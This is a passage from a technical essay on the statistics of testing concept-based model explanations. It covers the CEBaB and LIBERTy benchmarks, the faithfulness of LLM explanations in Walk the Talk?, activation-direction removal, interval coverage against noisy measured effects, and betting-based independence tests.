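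This difference can reverse the ranking of explanation methods. An earlier study found that counterfactual texts written by a language model gave better estimates on CEBaB than matching, which looks for an existing text with the desired concept value. Matching did better on LIBERTy. The table shows averages over five explained models and three datasets. Error distance combines three measures of the difference between estimated and measured effects. Order agreement is the share of comparisons in which the method correctly identified the larger of two effects, so guessing would score about 0.5.

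| Method | Error distance | Order agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a model fine-tuned for the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Toker and colleagues argue that a test against human edits measures how well a method imitates human editing rather than how well it estimates causal effects. This goes too far, since a model's response to an edited review is a real effect of changing its input. But they are right that a good score on one benchmark doesn't imply a good score on the other.

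The LIBERTy paper describes its effects for single pairs as exact. This holds within its causal model, which includes GPT-4o. If GPT-4o writes more confidently for men than for women, the measured effect of gender includes the effect of confidence. An average over about 1,000 pairs also has sampling error when used to estimate the effect on all texts the process could produce. LIBERTy's two scores, like CEBaB's, use only point estimates.

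### Models that give varying answers

Unlike a classifier, a language model that samples its answers can respond differently to the same text, so even the effect of one edit on one question is uncertain. In an example from *Walk the Talk?*, GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job and chose candidate B, a woman, in 74% of 100 trials. After the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it chose candidate B, now a man, in 30%. If the second version also had 100 trials, the estimated effect of 44 percentage points has a standard error of 6.3 points and a 95% interval of 32 to 56 points.

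The main experiments used 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 50 answers to each version of a question. GPT-4o wrote the versions, either replacing a concept's value or removing the concept. With that many answers, the standard error in the nursing example would be 9 points. The hierarchical Bayesian model reduces such errors by pooling information across questions.

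The method defines a concept's effect as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the answer distributions before and after the edit, averaged over the possible new values. This divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, which causes a problem for intervals. An irrelevant concept has a true effect of zero, but random variation makes the two estimated distributions differ at least slightly, so its estimated effect is positive. Computed directly from two sets of 50 answers to an unchanged question with three options, the estimate would average about 0.04. The Bayesian model reduces this noise, but nearly every draw from its posterior still gives a positive effect. The middle 90% of the draws therefore excludes zero, and the interval for an irrelevant concept would almost never contain the true value. An analyst could avoid this by checking intervals for the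 change in each answer's log-odds, which can be positive or negative.

The main results in *Walk the Talk?* give 90% credible intervals for the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the model's own explanations mention them. On the social-bias questions, the correlation was 0.75 for GPT-3.5 (0.42 to 1.00), 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.28 to 0.91) and 0.56 for GPT-4o (0.24 to 0.86). The paper concludes that GPT-3.5 gave more faithful explanations than the two more advanced models. The intervals give little support for this, because the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o is only about 0.7 standard errors if their errors are independent. The intervals also don't account for errors in the questions that GPT-4o rewrote, although the paper reports that some contained errors.

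Correlated concepts cause another difficulty, which the paper acknowledges. Suppose a medical question gives a pulse of 45 and also says that the patient has a slow heartbeat. Even if the model's answer depends entirely on the slow pulse, removing just one of these statements leaves the answer unchanged. Each statement therefore has a measured effect of zero, and the dependence would show only if both were removed.

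### Removing a direction from a layer

An analyst can also leave the input alone and change the model's activations. If $v$ is a CAV of length 1 and $a$ the activations of one input, she can remove the concept by setting

$$a' = a - (v \cdot a)\, v$$

and running the rest of the model on $a'$. For images this is much easier than drawing a zebra without stripes. One method in the CEBaB comparison, INLP, repeats the step: it trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, removes the direction the classifier used, and trains another on what remains.

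In the toy layer, suppose an image produces activations (3, 1). The concept activation is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, and removing it gives (1.44, −1.08). If the upper part of the model is linear, the output changes by −2.6 × 0.4 = −1.04. But many layers set negative values to zero, and in such a layer no image could produce an activation of −1.08. The upper part of the model would never have processed such a value during training, and if it is not linear, its response may have little to do with the concept. Abraham and colleagues warn that interventions on inputs or internal representations easily produce implausible states unless carefully controlled.

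A gentler change is to set the concept activation to its average over the reference examples. If that average is 2, the new activations are (2.64, 0.52), which an image could produce, and the output changes by −0.24. This is a different target from the −1.04 that results from setting the activation to zero, so the analyst has to decide which change "removing stripes" means. She can also make changes of the same size in random directions to see how strongly the model responds to damage in general.

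The evidence on removal methods is mixed. On CEBaB, INLP did as well as the best method on the direction of effects. On LIBERTy's medical self-reports, a related method, LEACE, had an error distance of 0.65 and an order agreement of 0.46, no better than guessing. The best matching method scored 0.36 and 0.75 there, though its averages include GPT-4o, whose activations were not available for LEACE.

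Removing a CAV is also a weak test of that same CAV. If the "CEO" direction partly represents pinstripes, removing it takes away pinstripes too, and the measured effect agrees with the sensitivity score because both contain the same error. If the upper part of the model is linear, they always agree. Editing inputs is a better test because the edits do not depend on the CAV.

### Coverage against a noisy measured effect

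An analyst who has measured the effects of edits could check directly how often a method's intervals contain those effects. CEBaB and LIBERTy do not score intervals, and the main experiments in *Walk the Talk?* report intervals without testing their coverage. The check is simple, but the measured effects also contain error.

Suppose a concept's true effect is $\theta$. The explanation estimates it as $E$ with standard error $s_E$, and the edits measure it as $M$ with standard error $s_M$. Both are normal around $\theta$ and independent. The 95% interval $E \pm 1.96\,s_E$ contains $M$ if the two differ by no more than $1.96\,s_E$. Their difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s_E^2 + s_M^2}$, so this happens with probability

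$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96\, s_E}{\sqrt{s_E^2 + s_M^2}}\right) - 1 .$$

If the standard errors are equal, the fraction is 1.96/1.414 = 1.386 and the probability is 83%. An analyst who expected 95% would reject a method whose intervals are correct. The remedy is the same as for a noisy large-sample reference. She should check whether $M$ lies within

$$E \pm 1.96\sqrt{s_E^2 + s_M^2},$$

which a correct method achieves in 95% of cases.

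The wider range makes the test fair but less sensitive. The last column of the table shows a method whose stated standard error is half the true one.

| $s_M$ divided by the true $s_E$ | Correct method, original interval | Correct method, widened | Overconfident method, widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 94% | 95% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 95% | 78% |
| 1 | 83% | 95% | 88% |
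| 2 | 62% | 95% | 93% |

When the measured effect is twice as noisy as the explanation, the overconfident method reaches 93%, and the analyst would need more than 400 independent concept-class pairs to distinguish this from 95%. When the measured effect is only a quarter as noisy as the explanation, a few dozen pairs are enough, but that precision can require many edits. If the effects of single edits have a standard deviation of 1 star and the explanation's standard error is 0.1, it takes 100 edit pairs to match that standard error and 1,600 to reach a quarter of it. CEBaB has only 260 pairs in which the noise label changes between positive and unknown.

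As in the large-sample tests, the two numbers should come from separate data. If the analyst computes both from the same reviews and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, then with equal standard errors the widened range of a correct method contains the measured effect in 99.4% of cases, so overconfident intervals can pass. If there are too few reviews to split, she can resample them, recompute both numbers each time, and use the spread of their difference in place of the square root.

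Widening the range does not correct a biased measurement. Suppose both standard errors are 0.1 and the edits also change the reviewer's tone, which adds 0.2 to every measured effect. A correct method's widened range then contains the measured effect in only 71% of cases. More edits and a more precise explanation would bring that percentage close to zero, even though the intervals would still be correct for the concept itself. A low percentage can therefore result from bad intervals, from edits that change too much, or from the explanation and the measurement defining the effect differently, and the analyst needs the rewriting control to distinguish these causes.

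The interval and the measured effect must also describe the same population. An interval for the average effect of food over all reviews should contain the average over many pairs, but it need not contain the effect for a particular review.

### Betting against independence

Some users only want to know whether a concept matters at all, and for them a controlled rate of false alarms may be enough. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, developed tests with such control for models that process images. Let $\hat Y$ be the model's output for one class and $Z_j$ the activation of concept $j$. Their simplest null hypothesis is that the two are statistically independent over the population of images,

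$$H_0:\ \hat Y \perp Z_j ,$$

whereas the t-test in TCAV has a null hypothesis about an average score of 0.5. A stricter version holds the other concepts fixed and tests whether $Z_j$ provides any further information about the output. There is also a version for a single image.

The test accumulates evidence as winnings in a game. The analyst takes two images and records the model's output and the concept activation for each. She then swaps the two concept activations to create artificial pairs. If output and concept are independent, real and swapped pairs have the same distribution, so nobody can profit on average by betting on which are real. She bets with a scoring rule learned from earlier images. Starting with a wealth of $K_0 = 1$, she has

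$$K_t = K_{t-1}\,(1 + v_t\,\kappa_t)$$

after round $t$, where $v_t$ is the fraction she bets and $\kappa_t$, between −1 and 1, is the payoff. She rejects the null hypothesis when her wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a significance level of 5%.

Under the null hypothesis, the bettor's average wealth stays at 1. If more than 5% of such games ever reached 20 and stopped there, the average would exceed 1, so the probability of a false rejection is at most 5%, however long she plays. If she bets half her wealth each round and wins 0.3 per unit bet, she reaches 20 after 22 rounds. If she wins 0.1 per unit, she needs 62. Teneggi and Sulam use these waiting times to rank concepts, though they say that guarantees about the times are an open question. To limit the share of false findings among 20 concepts, they raise the threshold to 400 for the first rejection, 200 for the second and 133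 for the third.

The stricter test also assumes that the analyst can draw realistic values of one concept given all the others. Suppose the model responds only to grass, and dogs usually appear on grass. If her sampler ignores this connection, it produces dogs without grass far too often. The artificial data are then easy to tell from real data, so she wins her bets and rejects the null hypothesis even though dogs have no effect.

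Teneggi and Sulam checked the error rate on artificial data for which they knew the correct distributions. They ran each test 100 times on up to 1,000 samples, and the share of false rejections stayed within 5%. This agrees with the theory, but a test with a true error rate of 8% would still produce five or fewer false rejections in 18% of such 100-run checks. In another experiment, a network counted coloured digits in images, and the researchers knew which counts were independent. The tests again controlled false rejections, but with only 100 samples, the stricter test ranked an irrelevant digit above a relevant one.

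On real photographs they had to estimate the distributions, so the stricter test's guarantee is only as good as the estimate. They also did not know which concepts had no effect. For animal pictures they tested ten attributes that each species has and ten that it lacks, and counted how many of the ten highest-ranked attributes the species has. The simple test got 65% right, the stricter one 57% and a linear surrogate model 53%, where random choice would get 50%. Some of the apparent errors may be correct, however, because an attribute the animal lacks can still matter to the model. For example, the absence of stripes may be good evidence for "horse".

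A valid rejection also does not necessarily mean that changing the concept would change the output. In the zebra network, stripes and the output are strongly dependent because of the manes, so the simple test rejects quickly. The stricter test, with manes in the concept set, never rejects because stripes don't vary once the manes are fixed. Both results are correct for the images, but neither shows that stripes contribute 0.1 to the logit. Statisticians often build an interval by testing every candidate value of an effect and keeping those they cannot reject. An independence test has no effect size to vary, so it cannot produce an interval this way.
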